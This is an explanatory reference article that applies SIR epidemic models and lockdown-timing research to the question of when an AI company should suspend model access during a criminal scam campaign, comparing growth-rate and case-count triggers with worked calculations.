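# When to restrict AI access during a fast-spreading misuse campaign: growth rate or case count as the trigger

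## What a trigger can measure: growth rate, new cases and active cases

When criminals use an AI model to run a fast-spreading fraud or hacking campaign, the company behind the model can suspend it by withdrawing access from all users or a large class of them. A suspension may slow the campaign for a time, but it also takes the model away from honest users. The harm to them grows the longer it lasts, so its timing matters. Whoever has the power to suspend the model needs a trigger, an observable condition that starts the restriction. If reports of an AI-enabled scam double every three days, for example, the trigger could be that growth rate or the number of reports.

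Governments faced the same choice with lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic. The mathematical theory of epidemics has exact results on when a temporary restriction should begin, but they must be applied with care because "the peak rate of spread" can mean at least four different moments in an outbreak, and the earliest can come weeks before the others.

### The SIR model

Most of these results concern the SIR model, which divides a population into susceptible, infectious and recovered people. It goes back to a 1927 paper by W. O. Kermack and A. G. McKendrick. In *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases*, Diekmann, Inaba and Thieme (2025) call that paper the highlight of their field and complain that later writers credit it only with the SIR model. The paper presents a far more general theory, in which a person's infectiousness can vary in any way with the time since infection.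 The SIR model is the simple case where people are equally infectious until they recover, and recover at a constant rate.

Write S, I and R for the shares of the population in the three groups, so that S + I + R = 1. In the scam, S would be the people who could still fall for it, I the victims or hijacked accounts through which it is spreading now, and R those through which it no longer spreads. (Not every scam passes from victim to victim, and the analogy is only as good as that resemblance.) Three equations describe how the shares change over time:

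dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

The term βSI is the rate of new cases. S and I are multiplied because each infection requires a susceptible person and an infectious person to meet, and β measures how readily such meetings lead to infection. The term γI is the rate of recoveries, and 1/γ is the average time a person stays infectious. Active cases are the people who are infectious at a given moment, and I is their share of the population. Epidemiologists call new cases "incidence" and active cases "prevalence".

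The ratio β/γ is R0, the number of people one case infects when everyone else is susceptible. (R0 is unrelated to the recovered share R.) The outbreak dies out if R0 is below 1 and grows if R0 is above 1. Growth uses up the susceptible pool, so each case infects only R0 × S others. Once S has fallen to 1/R0, each case infects just one other and active cases stop growing. This point is called the herd immunity threshold. With R0 = 2, the outbreak reaches it when half the population has caught the infection.

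Infections continue past that point. As Di Lauro, Kiss and Miller (2021), in *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control*, explain, the outbreak crosses the threshold just when active cases are most numerous, so the people who have escaped so far face the greatest risk they will ever face. The extra infections are the "overshoot". To find the final size, the share of the population that catches the infection by the end, one solves

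s = e^(−R0(1 − s))

where s is the share that escapes. Diekmann and colleagues read the equation as a consistency condition. The left side is the fraction that escapes infection. The right side is the probability that one person escapes, given the total exposure from an outbreak in which a fraction 1 − s fell ill. There is no neat formula for s, but a calculator finds it by repeated substitution. Faris (2021), in *The SIR model of an epidemic*, gives a final size of 80% for R0 = 2, 94% for R0 = 3 and 99.7% for R0 = 6. At R0 = 2, then, the overshoot alone is about 30% of the population.

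### Four moments that could count as the peak

Dividing dI/dt by I gives the growth rate of active cases, their proportional increase per unit of time:

r = βS − γ

S is the only quantity on the right that changes, and it only falls. So in an SIR outbreak without intervention, the growth rate is highest at the start and declines from then on. Its starting value is γ(R0 − 1), and the doubling time is 0.693 divided by the growth rate. For the scam that doubles every three days, the growth rate r is 0.231 per day.

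A high growth rate adds few new cases when there are only a handful to begin with. The daily increase in the number of active cases is the growth rate multiplied by the number of active cases, so it is greatest only when the outbreak is large and still growing fairly quickly. This moment of fastest rise is the first inflection point on a graph of active cases, where the curve is steepest. *What Can We Estimate from Fatality and Infectious Case Data* (2020) treats it as a quantity to estimate separately from the peak.

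New cases peak later still, because they can keep increasing for a while after recoveries have started to reduce the net rise. Active cases peak last, when recoveries equal new cases and the growth rate is zero. Even specialists use overlapping terms for these moments. Faris offers two "obvious measures" of how fast infections increase (new infections per unit of time, and the net change in active cases), then describes the peak of new cases as "the fastest increase of new infections", which many readers would take to mean the earlier moment when new cases are rising fastest.

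An example with R0 = 2 shows how far apart the moments lie. Dividing the second SIR equation by the first removes time from the problem, and integrating the result gives active cases as a function of the susceptible share alone:

I = 1 − S + ln(S)/R0

This assumes that the outbreak starts from a tiny number of cases in a fully susceptible population. Active cases peak when S = 1/R0 = 0.5. *Exact and approximate analytic solutions in the SIR epidemic model* (2020) derives the condition for the peak of new cases, I = S − 1/R0, which together with the formula above gives S = 0.637. Active cases rise fastest when the derivative of (R0S − 1)I is zero, which leads to 4SI = (2S − 1)² and S = 0.775. The results in the table are this reference's own calculation, with new cases measured as a share of the population per average infectious period.

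| Moment | Ever infected | Active cases | New cases | Growth rate of active cases, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate highest | about 0% | near 0% | near 0% | 100% |
| Fastest rise | 22.5% | 9.8% | 15.1% | 55% |
| Peak of new cases | 36% | 13.7% | 17.5% | 27% |
| Peak of active cases | 50% | 15.3% | 15.3% | 0% |

If active cases double every three days at first and R0 is 2, the average infectious period is 4.3 days. The outbreak takes about 25 days to go from 0.1% of the population ever infected to the fastest rise in active cases. New cases peak less than four days later, and active cases peak less than four days after that. In that week, the share ever infected goes from 22.5% to 50%. A decision-maker who waits for new cases to stop rising acts about halfway through the week, when 36% have already been infected.

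The gaps also depend on R0. As R0 increases, the point at which new cases peak levels off near half the population ever infected, while the herd immunity threshold keeps climbing towards 100%. At R0 = 6, new cases peak at about 47% ever infected and active cases at 83%. Active cases peak at the threshold in the SIR model, but Diekmann and colleagues point out that this is a special feature of that model. If there is a delay between catching an infection and being able to pass it on, for instance, people who were already infected keep joining the infectious group after the threshold has been passed.

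"Growth rate" can refer to new cases or active cases. The last column of the table describes active cases, but growth estimates usually come from reports of new cases. The two growth rates are equal early in an outbreak but later diverge. At the 36% mark, growth in new cases has fallen to zero, while active cases are still growing at about a quarter of their original rate.

In real outbreaks, the growth rate rises and falls as people change their behaviour, governments impose and lift rules, and new variants arrive, rather than declining smoothly as it does in the model. In *Instantaneous reproduction number and epidemic growth rate for predicting COVID-19 waves*, Llorca, Gómez-Acebo and colleagues (2023) tracked the growth rate through Spain's second to sixth COVID-19 waves, leaving out the first because its data were much less reliable. In the third to sixth waves, the growth rate peaked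 four weeks before daily cases did. The second wave built up gradually, and its growth rate peaked twice, about 15 weeks and three weeks before the peak in cases. They conclude that the growth rate can be used to anticipate a wave. Some lead is mathematically inevitable, because growth in new cases is zero when new cases peak and so must have been highest earlier. The paper's main finding is therefore the length of the lead, and four weeks is enough time to act.

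### Triggers that use a count

Llorca and colleagues distinguish measures of "state", which give the current burden of disease, from measures of "trend", which give the direction and pace of change. A count trigger uses a measure of state and starts the restriction when a case count passes a set level.

A case-count trigger could use active cases, new cases or all cases so far. Active cases appear most often in the theory, but hardly anyone observes them. Murph, Gibson and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Incidence and Prevalence Peak Data for SIR Forecasting Applications*, note that most monitoring systems approximate the daily number of new cases. They also show that fitting an SIR model to new cases as if they were active cases biases the estimates of its parameters. Earlier forecasting work had done this because the available formulas were for active cases. Beregi and Parag (2025), in *Optimal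 algorithms for controlling infectious diseases in real time*, chose new cases because measuring active cases usually takes a special testing programme, such as the REACT surveys in the United Kingdom. One of the simple rules they use as a benchmark for COVID-19 starts a lockdown at 2,500 cases a day and lifts it at 1,500.

Cumulative cases have a mathematical advantage as a trigger because the count only goes up. Active and new cases rise and then fall, so they pass most levels below their peak twice and never reach any level above it. Di Lauro and colleagues used cumulative cases for their trigger because this let them represent any starting time with a single threshold.

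Whichever count the trigger uses, the right level depends on the size of the susceptible pool. Suppose that one million people could fall for the scam, that one victim in ten reports it, and that the aim is to suspend the model when active cases are rising fastest. In the R0 = 2 example, that happens when 22.5% of the pool, or 225,000 people, have become victims, so the trigger should be 22,500 reports. If only one victim in twenty reports the scam, that trigger isn't reached until there are 450,000 victims, close to the peak of active cases. An error in the estimated size of the pool would mistime the suspension in a similar way. The right level also depends on R0, which nobody knows well early in an outbreak. *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control* (Morris, Rossine and colleagues, 2020) notes that to act at the best moment, policymakers would have to estimate the number of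 active cases, R0 and the recovery rate, often from very limited data and with an uncertain preparation time.

### Triggers that use growth

A growth trigger avoids some of these demands. If one victim in ten reports the scam this week and one in ten reports it next week, the number of reports grows as fast as the number of victims, and nobody needs to know the reporting fraction or the size of the pool. This holds only while the reporting fraction is steady. *A quantitative compendium of COVID-19 epidemiology* (2020) warns that a change in the share of cases detected, such as from increased testing, biases growth estimates. Press coverage of a scam could have the same effect. If it doubled the reporting fraction over a week, it would add about 0.1 per day to the apparent growth rate, and a campaign that really doubled every three days would seem to double about every two days. Reports also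 arrive late, which hampers both kinds of trigger.

The growth rate, r, is also easier to estimate than R0, or than R, the number of others whom one case infects under current conditions. The growth rate can be read off a curve of cases, while estimating R requires an assumption about the generation interval, the time between one infection and the next in a chain. Dushoff and Park (2021), in *Speed and strength of an epidemic intervention*, call r the "speed" of an epidemic and R its "strength", and the two can diverge widely. In their examples, HIV in South Africa in the 1990s grew at about 0.45 per year, doubling every year and a half, while they assume that COVID-19 without restrictions doubled every three days.

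That assumption substantially affects the estimate of R0. In the SIR model, R0 equals 1 + rT, where T is the mean generation interval. If every interval has the same length, R0 equals e^(rT), the formula that *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* uses for mosquito-borne viruses. For the scam that doubles every three days, with a mean interval of 4.3 days, the SIR formula gives an R0 of 2, a herd immunity threshold of 50% and a final size of 80%. The equal-interval formula gives an R0 of about 2.7, a threshold of 63% and a final size of 92%. Both results are compatible with the same observed growth, so a growth trigger does not show how large the outbreak will become.

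The growth rate also doesn't measure how large the outbreak is now. In the R0 = 2 example, it is still at 98% of its starting value when 1% of the pool have become victims, and at 90% when 5% have. No practical measurement could distinguish the 98% rate from the starting rate. A rule such as "suspend when growth exceeds some level" therefore takes effect almost at once or not at all. *Effect of lockdown interventions to control the COVID-19 epidemic in India* (2020) simulates a rule of this type, which locks down a district when its R is above 1 and releases it when R falls below 0.5. Without other measures in place, R is above 1 from the first case in any district where the disease can spread.

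A reversed rule would restrict access once growth has slowed to a set fraction of its starting value. In the example, a fall to 55% would mark the fastest rise, even if nothing were known about the susceptible pool. But that fraction depends on R0, and growth can slow for reasons unrelated to the pool, such as potential victims becoming more careful or the criminals running short of staff to handle replies.

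The best direct comparison of count and growth triggers comes from malaria research. *Alert Threshold Algorithms and Malaria Epidemic Detection* (Teklehaimanot, Schwartz and colleagues, 2004) tested several alert rules on about ten years of weekly records from health facilities in ten Ethiopian districts, covering 687,903 cases. One rule triggered an alert when cases exceeded a chosen percentile of the figures for the same week in other years. Another triggered an alert when the growth rate, measured as the slope of cases on a logarithmic scale, exceeded a threshold. Every rule required two weeks in a row above its threshold. The paper scored each rule by the number of excess cases in a window starting two weeks after the alert, since a prompt response might have prevented those cases.

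The percentile rule did at least as well as the others across the range of alert frequencies. Set at the 85th percentile, it gave 0.72 alerts per district per year and caught about 32% of the preventable cases. The growth rule did only slightly better than alerts on random dates. According to Teklehaimanot and colleagues, this was because the largest proportional jumps tended to come when case numbers were very low, perhaps by chance. For example, a district that goes from two cases to six has tripled its count but may have no epidemic.

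Malaria in Ethiopia is seasonal, and the percentile rule relies on records from other years. A new scam has no such records, but the growth rule doesn't need them. However, the growth rule's failure at low numbers would matter just as much early in a fraud campaign, when there are also only a few reports.

Parag, Thompson and Donnelly (2022), in *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?*, show that any growth estimate from noisy case data depends on choices about smoothing, and that these choices can amount to assumptions about how the disease spreads. Heavier smoothing gives fewer false alarms but responds more slowly to real changes. *The impact of signal variability on COVID-19 epidemic growth rate estimation* finds this trade-off in wastewater data, where the more responsive settings tended to pick up growth earlier but produced many changes of direction that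 did not last.

Relying on growth alone therefore seems unwise. Parag and colleagues note that zero growth calls for very different policies depending on whether cases are many or few. *Estimation of reproduction numbers in real time*, which draws on the work of modellers who advised the British government, concludes that no single measure is enough to guide policy. A combined rule could require a minimum number of reports before growth counted. This would screen out the jumps from two to six, but somebody would still have to choose the minimum.

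### What the restriction is for

That choice depends on the goal, and the theory uses three. The first is to minimize total cases, known as the final size. The second is to minimize the peak of active cases, which matters when something has a fixed capacity, such as hospital beds or a bank's fraud team. The third is to minimize total harm from both the infections and the restriction itself. Beregi and Parag pursue a version of this third goal with an algorithm that penalizes each day of lockdown and daily infections that stray from a target level, with an extra penalty for large overshoots. Di Lauro and colleagues also consider simply delaying cases, which helps if a treatment (or, for a scam, a filter that blocks it) is on the way.

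These goals have different best starting dates, even when the data are perfect. For a single outbreak with one short restriction, Di Lauro and colleagues find that the best time to start is at the first sign of infection if the goal is delay, well before active cases would have peaked if the goal is the lowest peak, and close to when they would have peaked if the goal is the fewest total cases.

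## A single short lockdown that aims for the fewest infections

The last of these results is counterintuitive, because a government that followed it would let an outbreak grow almost unchecked before acting. It concerns only which starting date gives the smallest final size when a government can impose one lockdown of a fixed length and people go back to normal for good afterwards.

### Overshoot and postponement

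If more than 1/R0 of the population is still susceptible when a lockdown ends, each case again infects more than one other person, and the outbreak resumes from the remaining cases. The total share infected therefore reaches at least the herd immunity threshold. Britton and Leskelä prove in *Optimal intervention strategies for minimizing total incidence during an epidemic* (2022) that this minimum applies to every restriction whose strength, added up over time, is finite. A temporary lockdown can prevent only the overshoot, meaning infections beyond the threshold, which is about 30% of the population when R0 is 2.

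An early lockdown barely reduces the overshoot. Active cases fall, but hardly anyone has had the infection yet, so the susceptible pool is still nearly full when the lockdown ends, and the remaining cases start much the same outbreak again. The delay in this paragraph is this reference's own calculation from the SIR equations. During a complete lockdown of D days, active cases shrink at the rate γ. Afterwards they grow at the rate γ(R0 − 1), so they take another D/(R0 − 1) days to return to their earlier level. The outbreak then runs its original course, D × R0/(R0 − 1) days late. A two-week lockdown therefore delays the outbreak by four weeks if R0 is 2 and three weeks if R0 is 3.

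Early and late interruptions had different effects in the 2009 influenza pandemic. When the virus first spread beyond Mexico, many schools closed after their first case. Di Lauro and colleagues point out that almost as many people were susceptible when these schools reopened as when they closed, so the closures gained time to prepare but hardly changed the size of the later outbreak. The British summer holidays interrupted the pandemic later, and evidence suggests that they split it into two smaller waves and significantly reduced total infections. Di Lauro and colleagues also cite evidence that some American cities that intervened later in the 1918 pandemic had fewer deaths, although those cities also differed in other ways.

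### The best start for a complete lockdown

Rearranging the earlier formula for active cases gives

S + I − ln(S)/R0 = 1

Call the left side C. It stays at 1 for as long as the outbreak runs unrestricted. A lockdown lowers C, which then stays at its new value once the lockdown is over. When the outbreak ends, I is zero, so the share that escapes infection, s, satisfies

s − ln(s)/R0 = C

Because s is always below 1/R0 at the end of an outbreak, a lower C means a larger s. The best lockdown therefore lowers C the most.

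In a complete lockdown nobody catches the infection, so S does not change. Active cases fall to a fraction q of their starting number, where q = e^(−γD). At the end of the lockdown, C equals S + qI − ln(S)/R0. Replacing I with 1 − S + ln(S)/R0 gives

C = (1 − q)(S − ln(S)/R0) + q

Here S is the susceptible share when the lockdown starts, the only thing the government can choose. The derivative with respect to S is (1 − q)(1 − 1/(R0S)), which is zero when S = 1/R0. The length of the lockdown affects only q, which doesn't change where the minimum lies. The best time to start a lockdown of any length is therefore when active cases peak and their growth rate is zero.

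Bliman and Duprez (2020) prove the same result in *How Best Can Finite-Time Social Distancing Reduce Epidemic Final Size?*, using a version of the formula that makes the reason clearer. In the notation used here, the formula is C = 1 − (1 − q)I. A complete lockdown lets a share 1 − q of the active cases recover without infecting anyone, so it is most effective when the number of active cases is highest.

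The table applies the formula to the scam from the previous section, with R0 = 2 and an initial doubling time of three days. It assumes that a two-week suspension stops all spread. The figures are this reference's own calculation.

| Start of the two-week suspension | Ever infected at the start | Final size |
|---|---|---|
| Very early | 1% | 79% |
| Fastest rise | 22.5% | 71% |
| Peak of new cases | 36% | 63% |
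| Peak of active cases | 50% | 57% |
| Three days after the peak of active cases | 60% | 62% |
| No suspension | – | 80% |

A trigger based on a high growth rate would start the suspension near the top of the table, where it achieves almost nothing. Starting at the fastest rise, about a week before the peak of active cases, loses more than half of the possible benefit. Even starting at the peak of new cases, the turning point easiest to see in reports, is too early.

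### Why a partial lockdown starts earlier

Real lockdowns let some transmission through. During a lockdown, C falls at a rate proportional to the number of active cases, so its total fall depends on the number of active cases each day, summed over the days of the lockdown. Di Lauro and colleagues reach the same rule by asking which timing blocks the most transmissions.

Around the peak, the number of active cases hardly changes from day to day, so a lockdown that starts a day earlier begins with almost as many active cases but more susceptible people. In a partial lockdown, more new infections then replace the people who recover, so active cases decline more slowly. The lockdown therefore covers more days of infectiousness, which is the advantage of starting earlier. A complete lockdown prevents all new infections, so active cases decline at the same rate however many people are susceptible,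 and starting earlier doesn't have this advantage.

Atias and Assaf (2024), in *Optimal reduction of an epidemic outbreak size via temporary quarantine*, calculate how much earlier the start should be. The best susceptible share at the start is approximately

S = 1/R0 + ξL(R0 − ln(R0) − 1)/(2R0)

where ξ is the share of transmission that continues and L is the length of the lockdown, measured in average infectious periods. The second term disappears if the lockdown is complete or very short. For a two-week suspension of the scam that stops 75% of the spread, the formula gives S = 0.56. The suspension should start when 44% of the pool have become victims, less than two days before active cases would have peaked. Their growth rate is then about 12% of its initial value.

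Atias and Assaf derived the formula for short lockdowns, but it is also reasonably accurate for longer ones. Rozán, Kuperman and Bouzat (2026), in *Analysis of non pharmaceutical interventions with SIR epidemic models*, tested it on a weak lockdown that lasted four infectious periods and let 70% of transmission continue, with R0 = 1.8. According to the formula, the best time to start was when 72% of the population was still susceptible, and the true optimum was 70%.

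Weaker and longer lockdowns should start earlier still. *How to Minimize the Attack Rate during Multiple Influenza Outbreaks* finds that among long interventions, strong ones should start late, at the peak, while weak ones may start early. But even when the lockdown is fairly weak, waiting for the peak causes only slightly more infections than starting at the best time. *Exploring epidemic control policies using nonlinear programming and mathematical models* simulates a lockdown of about 20 days that halves transmission, with R0 = 2 and an infectious period of four days. Without a lockdown, 79% of the population are infected. Starting at the peak, on day 17.5, reduces this to 63%, and starting at the best time, day 14.3, reduces it to 59%.

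The result also holds without the SIR model's simplest assumptions. *Assessing the consequences of quarantines during a pandemic* adds a delay between catching an infection and becoming infectious, and still finds that starting just before the peak minimizes deaths. Atias and Assaf repeat their analysis on networks in which some people have many more contacts than others. The best start again approaches the herd immunity threshold as the lockdown gets shorter, although the threshold is no longer exactly 1/R0.

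### One block at full strength

Feng, Iyer and Li (2020) prove in *Scheduling fixed length quarantines to minimize the total number of fatalities* that, for a lockdown of given strength and total length, the schedule with the smallest final size is always a single unbroken interval. Two weeks now and two weeks later, for example, can't do better than the best-timed four-week lockdown. If the outbreak starts from few enough cases, the best interval contains the peak of active cases. In their proof, when the last of several blocks is well placed, moving the block before it slightly later always reduces the final size, so no schedule with a gap can be the best one.

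In their example, a disease has an R0 of 2.1 and a 14-day infectious period, and a 30-day quarantine cuts R0 to 0.8. With the best timing, the quarantine lowers the share of the population ever infected from 82% to 70%. It barely changes that share if it comes much too early or too late.

Britton and Leskelä allow the strength to vary as well. They give the government a budget equal to strength multiplied by time, so 20 days at 75% use up as much of it as 30 days at 50%. The government may tighten and loosen the rules gradually or impose several lockdowns, but the best plan is still one lockdown at the greatest strength allowed, for as long as the budget lasts. For the scam, this would favour a full suspension for one week over a two-week limit that halved the spread. But Britton and Leskelä doubt that the harm from restrictions grows in proportion to their strength. If losing half their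 access harms honest users much less than half as much as losing all of it, the milder limit could be better.

### The cost of bad timing

Britton and Leskelä illustrate their theorem with a disease that has an R0 of 3 and an infectious period of five days, in an outbreak that starts with 1,000 infectious people in a population of 10 million. Without restrictions, 94.0% of people catch it, and the lowest achievable share is 66.6%. A complete lockdown should start on day 24.94, when the outbreak reaches the herd immunity threshold. For a 20-day lockdown that cuts transmission by 75%, the best start is day 23.6, and 75.8% of people are eventually infected.

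Starting a week too early or too late loses most of this benefit. By this reference's own calculation with the same settings, the final size is about 91% if the lockdown starts a week early and about 89% if it starts a week late. The window for a useful start is short because active cases would increase about 16-fold in a week at the initial growth rate.

A longer lockdown can lead to more infections if it starts too early. Britton and Leskelä keep the end date of the best 20-day lockdown and add seven days of the same restrictions at the beginning. The final size rises from 75.8% to 90.7%, so about 20% more people catch the infection. Only about 10% of the population have caught it by the new start date (again this reference's calculation), and the restrictions then leave many people susceptible to a second wave. Starting the same 27-day lockdown on day 23.4 would have reduced the final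 size to 72.3%. Adding days at the end of a lockdown never increases the final size.

The right moment can also differ from place to place. Di Lauro and colleagues simulate nine loosely connected communities whose outbreaks peak at different times. Locking down each community according to its own case count works much better than locking down all nine together, because on any shared date some outbreaks are nearly over while others have barely begun. In one simulated example, separate timing reduces the share of people infected across all nine from 75% to 63%. Similarly, if a scam reaches different countries at different times, a company that suspends an AI model worldwide can't choose a date that suits them all.

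### When waiting is a mistake

Everything so far assumes that the restriction must end on schedule, whatever the state of the outbreak. Di Lauro and colleagues propose a test of whether a restriction can be sustained instead. It is sustainable if the government would keep it in place even if infections stayed at or above their current level and would increase further once it ended. In that case, there is no reason to save the restriction for the peak. A company prepared to keep a model offline until it has solved the problem would pass this test.

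An early restriction can also end a small outbreak. In the equations, active cases never reach zero, so the outbreak can always grow back. Real cases are whole people or computers, and the last one can recover without infecting anyone. After a complete two-week suspension of the scam, about 4% of the active cases would remain. If there were 20 at the start, fewer than one would be left on average, and the scam might well die out unless someone reintroduced it. Britton and Leskelä acknowledge that models like theirs cannot be used to evaluate early elimination, a strategy some countries pursued against COVID-19.

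The argument also assumes that no better measure than the restriction will arrive soon. The floor exists because people who escape infection during the lockdown can still be infected afterwards. A vaccine would prevent those later infections, just as a filter that blocks the scam would prevent later victims. If a filter will be ready within four weeks, a two-week suspension at the first sign of the scam can hold it back until then and spare nearly everyone. If the suspension waited for the peak, the scam would reach people whom the filter could have protected.

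Finally, each infection has to use up a susceptible person, because waiting helps only by shrinking the pool that could feed a rebound. If people could fall for the scam repeatedly, or if new targets were practically unlimited, the pool would not shrink and the growth rate would return to its old value after any suspension. Fraud and hacking may be closer to this case than to measles. In this case, active cases on a given later date would be the same whether the suspension came early or late, but an early suspension would mean fewer total cases by that date.

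Even where all these conditions hold, the fewest infections may not mean the least harm. Bliman and Duprez apply their method to France in the spring of 2020, with an R0 of about 2.9. The real lockdown lasted from 17 March to 11 May and let about 23% of transmission continue. A 30-day lockdown of the same strength would have minimized total infections if it had started on 19 May, after the real one had ended. It would have increased the share who escaped infection from 7% to 22%. But at the peak, almost 30% of the population, or about 20 million people, would have been infectious. Bliman and Duprez call such a strategy unsustainable, and note that the French government aimed to keep hospitals from being overwhelmed and to make contact tracing feasible.

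Feng and colleagues treat minimizing infections as the same as minimizing deaths, which is correct only if a constant share of cases is fatal. They note that the death rate from COVID-19 almost doubled where cases exceeded the capacity of the health system. A lockdown timed for the fewest infections does little to keep cases within that capacity. In Britton and Leskelä's example, it lowers the peak of active cases only from 30.0% of the population to 28.9%.

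## A single lockdown that aims for the lowest peak

The lowest peak is worth aiming for when crowding makes each case more harmful, as it can in hospitals. *Impact of Hospital Strain on Excess Deaths During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (French, Hulse and colleagues, 2021) describes how surges led some American hospitals to adopt "crisis standards of care", under which staff stop seeking the best outcome for each patient and try to meet the immediate needs of a larger group. *Association of Intensive Care Unit Patient Load and Demand With Mortality Rates* analyses 8,516 COVID-19 patients in 88 US veterans' hospitals. Patients treated in intensive care when demand was at its peak had nearly twice the risk of dying as those treated when demand was low.

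Crowding isn't always so dangerous. *Intensive care unit caseload and workload and their association with outcomes* uses Austrian records of 415,584 admissions from 2013 to 2022 and finds no statistically significant link between overfull units and deaths over the whole period. But from 2020 to 2022, the risk of death was 18% higher in units above capacity than in units 76–100% full. A backlog at a bank's fraud team could also make losses permanent if the team can recover stolen money only within hours of a payment.

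### Two equal peaks

A complete lockdown that starts when active cases peak gives the fewest total infections but comes too late to lower the peak. Starting earlier lowers the first peak but leaves a larger rebound, so the higher of the two is as low as possible when they are equal. Di Lauro and colleagues find this pattern for short interventions, with active cases falling at first and then rebounding to the level at which the intervention began.

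The formulas from the previous section give the exact trigger. Without a lockdown, C is 1 and active cases peak when S = 1/R0, at a height of

P = 1 − (1 + ln(R0))/R0

A complete lockdown that starts when active cases are I lowers C to 1 − (1 − q)I, where q is the fraction of active cases left at the end. If the lockdown starts before the herd immunity threshold, the rebound also peaks at S = 1/R0, and its height is lower by the same amount: P − (1 − q)I. Setting this equal to I, the height of the first peak, gives

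I = P/(2 − q)

The lockdown should start when active cases reach this level. As the lockdown gets longer, q approaches zero and the trigger approaches half the uncontrolled peak. Morris and colleagues prove that this is the limit for a single complete lockdown of any length, because such a lockdown leaves the susceptible pool unchanged.

Several lockdowns can keep the peak lower than one does. If each of K equal, complete lockdowns starts when active cases reach the same level, each lowers the later peak by 1 − q times that level. The best level is P/(1 + K(1 − q)), which reduces to the earlier rule when K is 1. For the scam with R0 = 2 and a three-day doubling time, one two-week suspension limits the peak to 7.8% of the pool, while two separate one-week suspensions limit it to 5.9% (this reference's own calculation). However, splitting a lockdown never reduces total infections.

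### How close the trigger is to the fastest rise

The rule's trigger is a count of active cases. The table compares it with the count when active cases are rising fastest. All figures are this reference's own calculations.

| | R0 = 2 | R0 = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for a very long lockdown (q near 0) | 7.7% | 15.0% |
| Trigger for a lockdown that halves active cases (q = 0.5) | 10.2% | 20.0% |
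| Trigger for a very short lockdown (q near 1) | 15.3% | 30.0% |
| Active cases at the fastest rise | 9.8% | 18.6% |

For many lockdown lengths, the trigger is close to the point where active cases rise fastest, but the two don't coincide in general. Active cases rise fastest at 64% of their uncontrolled peak if R0 is 2 and at 62% if R0 is 3. The trigger can be anywhere from half the uncontrolled peak to nearly all of it, depending on the length of the lockdown. It matches the point of fastest rise exactly only when the lockdown lasts about 0.85 infectious periods for R0 = 2, or 0.97 for R0 = 3. In the scam, that would be a suspension of just under four days.

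For a two-week suspension of the scam, the trigger comes about a day and a half before the fastest rise and nearly nine days before active cases would have peaked. By then, 17% of the pool have become victims, and the growth rate of active cases is still 65% of its initial value. If the pool is one million people and one victim in ten reports the scam, the company should act at about 17,000 reports.

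Although the trigger is a count, setting it requires an estimate of R0, which usually comes from the growth rate. As the first section explained, a three-day doubling time is compatible with an R0 of 2 or 2.7. The rule gives a trigger of 7.8% for an R0 of 2 and 13.5% for an R0 of 2.7. If R0 is 2, a company that used the 13.5% trigger would act about five days late and lose most of the benefit.

Partial lockdowns can also produce two equal peaks, but active cases may keep rising after a weak lockdown starts, so the first peak can come during it. In the example from the previous section with R0 = 1.8, where 70% of transmission continued for four infectious periods, Rozán and colleagues find that the peak is lowest when the lockdown starts with 88% of the population still susceptible. Waiting until only 70% are susceptible minimizes total infections but makes the peak almost twice as high. Starting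 at 88% instead raises the share of the population infected only slightly, from 63% to 66%.

The order is the same in all their examples, including outbreaks on networks of contacts. In the network simulations, measures that make each contact less infectious, such as masks, lead to a lower rebound than measures that achieve the same reduction in R0 by reducing the number of contacts.

### Maintain, then suppress

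Morris and colleagues prove that when restrictions can last only a fixed time but can vary in strength from moment to moment, exactly one policy gives the lowest peak. It first allows just enough transmission for each case to infect one other, so active cases stay level while the susceptible pool shrinks. It then stops transmission completely until the time runs out.

The order matters because the rebound depends on how many people are susceptible and how many are infectious when the restriction ends. Holding active cases at the highest level the policy allows reduces the number of susceptible people as fast as possible without raising the peak. The complete stop then reduces the number of infectious people just before the return to normal, and the rebound peaks at the same height as the plateau.

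Longer restrictions should start earlier and spend a larger share of their time holding cases level. Short restrictions should skip that phase and stop transmission from the outset. For the scam, this applies to suspensions of up to about 4.4 days. The best two-week policy would hold active cases at 6.2% of the pool for nine days and stop the spread completely for five, compared with a peak of 7.8% under a complete suspension for the full two weeks. (These figures apply the formulas of Morris and colleagues to the scam.)

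Governments could hardly adjust contacts so finely, so Morris and colleagues also test a lockdown with one fixed strength. If its strength and start are well chosen, this lockdown does almost as well as the ideal policy. A moderate lockdown resembles the two phases. At first it mainly depletes the susceptible pool, and as the pool shrinks, active cases begin to fall. In their main example, R0 is 3, the infectious period is 14 days and restrictions last 28 days. The ideal policy and the best fixed-strength lockdown both reduce the peak from about 30% of the population to under 15%, and a complete lockdown reduces it to 16%.

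### Acting too early or too late

These reductions depend on precise timing, because the best time to start is while active cases are rising steeply. The table shows the highest level of active cases when a complete lockdown starts a week too early or too late. The figures are this reference's own calculations, based on the main example of Morris and colleagues and the two-week suspension of the scam.

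| Start of the lockdown | Disease, 28-day lockdown | Scam, two-week suspension |
|---|---|---|
| One week early | 23.3% | 13.3% |
| Best time | 16.1% | 7.8% |
| One week late | 25.5% | 15.0% |
| No lockdown | 30.0% | 15.3% |

Morris and colleagues say that an intervention that starts a week late barely lowers the peak, especially if it is a complete lockdown. That overstates the effect of delay for the disease, where a late complete lockdown still achieves about a third of the possible reduction. It is accurate for the scam, which spreads faster. Starting the suspension even three days early raises the scam's peak to 10.8%, and starting it three days late raises the peak to 11.5%.

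Starting late does more harm than starting early because the outbreak grows by larger absolute amounts as time passes. In the scam, active cases increase by 5.7 percentage points in the week before the best start and by 7.1 in the week after it. An early start also leaves the government time to prepare for the highest peak or impose new restrictions, whereas after a late start that peak has already occurred. Morris and colleagues conclude that if an outbreak doesn't rebound after a short lockdown, the government probably acted too late to get the lowest peak.

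They also argue that a second wave is easier to manage than the first, because hospitals have had time to add capacity, treatments may be available, and researchers know more about the disease. The equations don't include these advantages, which strengthen the case for erring on the early side.

Weak measures that last for the whole epidemic make the timing of a lockdown matter less because they slow the rise in cases. Morris and colleagues simulate one that reduces R0 by 25%. In their main example, this measure alone would lower the peak to 19.5% (this reference's calculation), which is lower than with either of the mistimed lockdowns in the table. It adds little to a perfectly timed lockdown but greatly reduces the damage from a late one. For an AI model, limits on suspicious uses might have a similar effect if the company could keep them in place without much harm to honest users.

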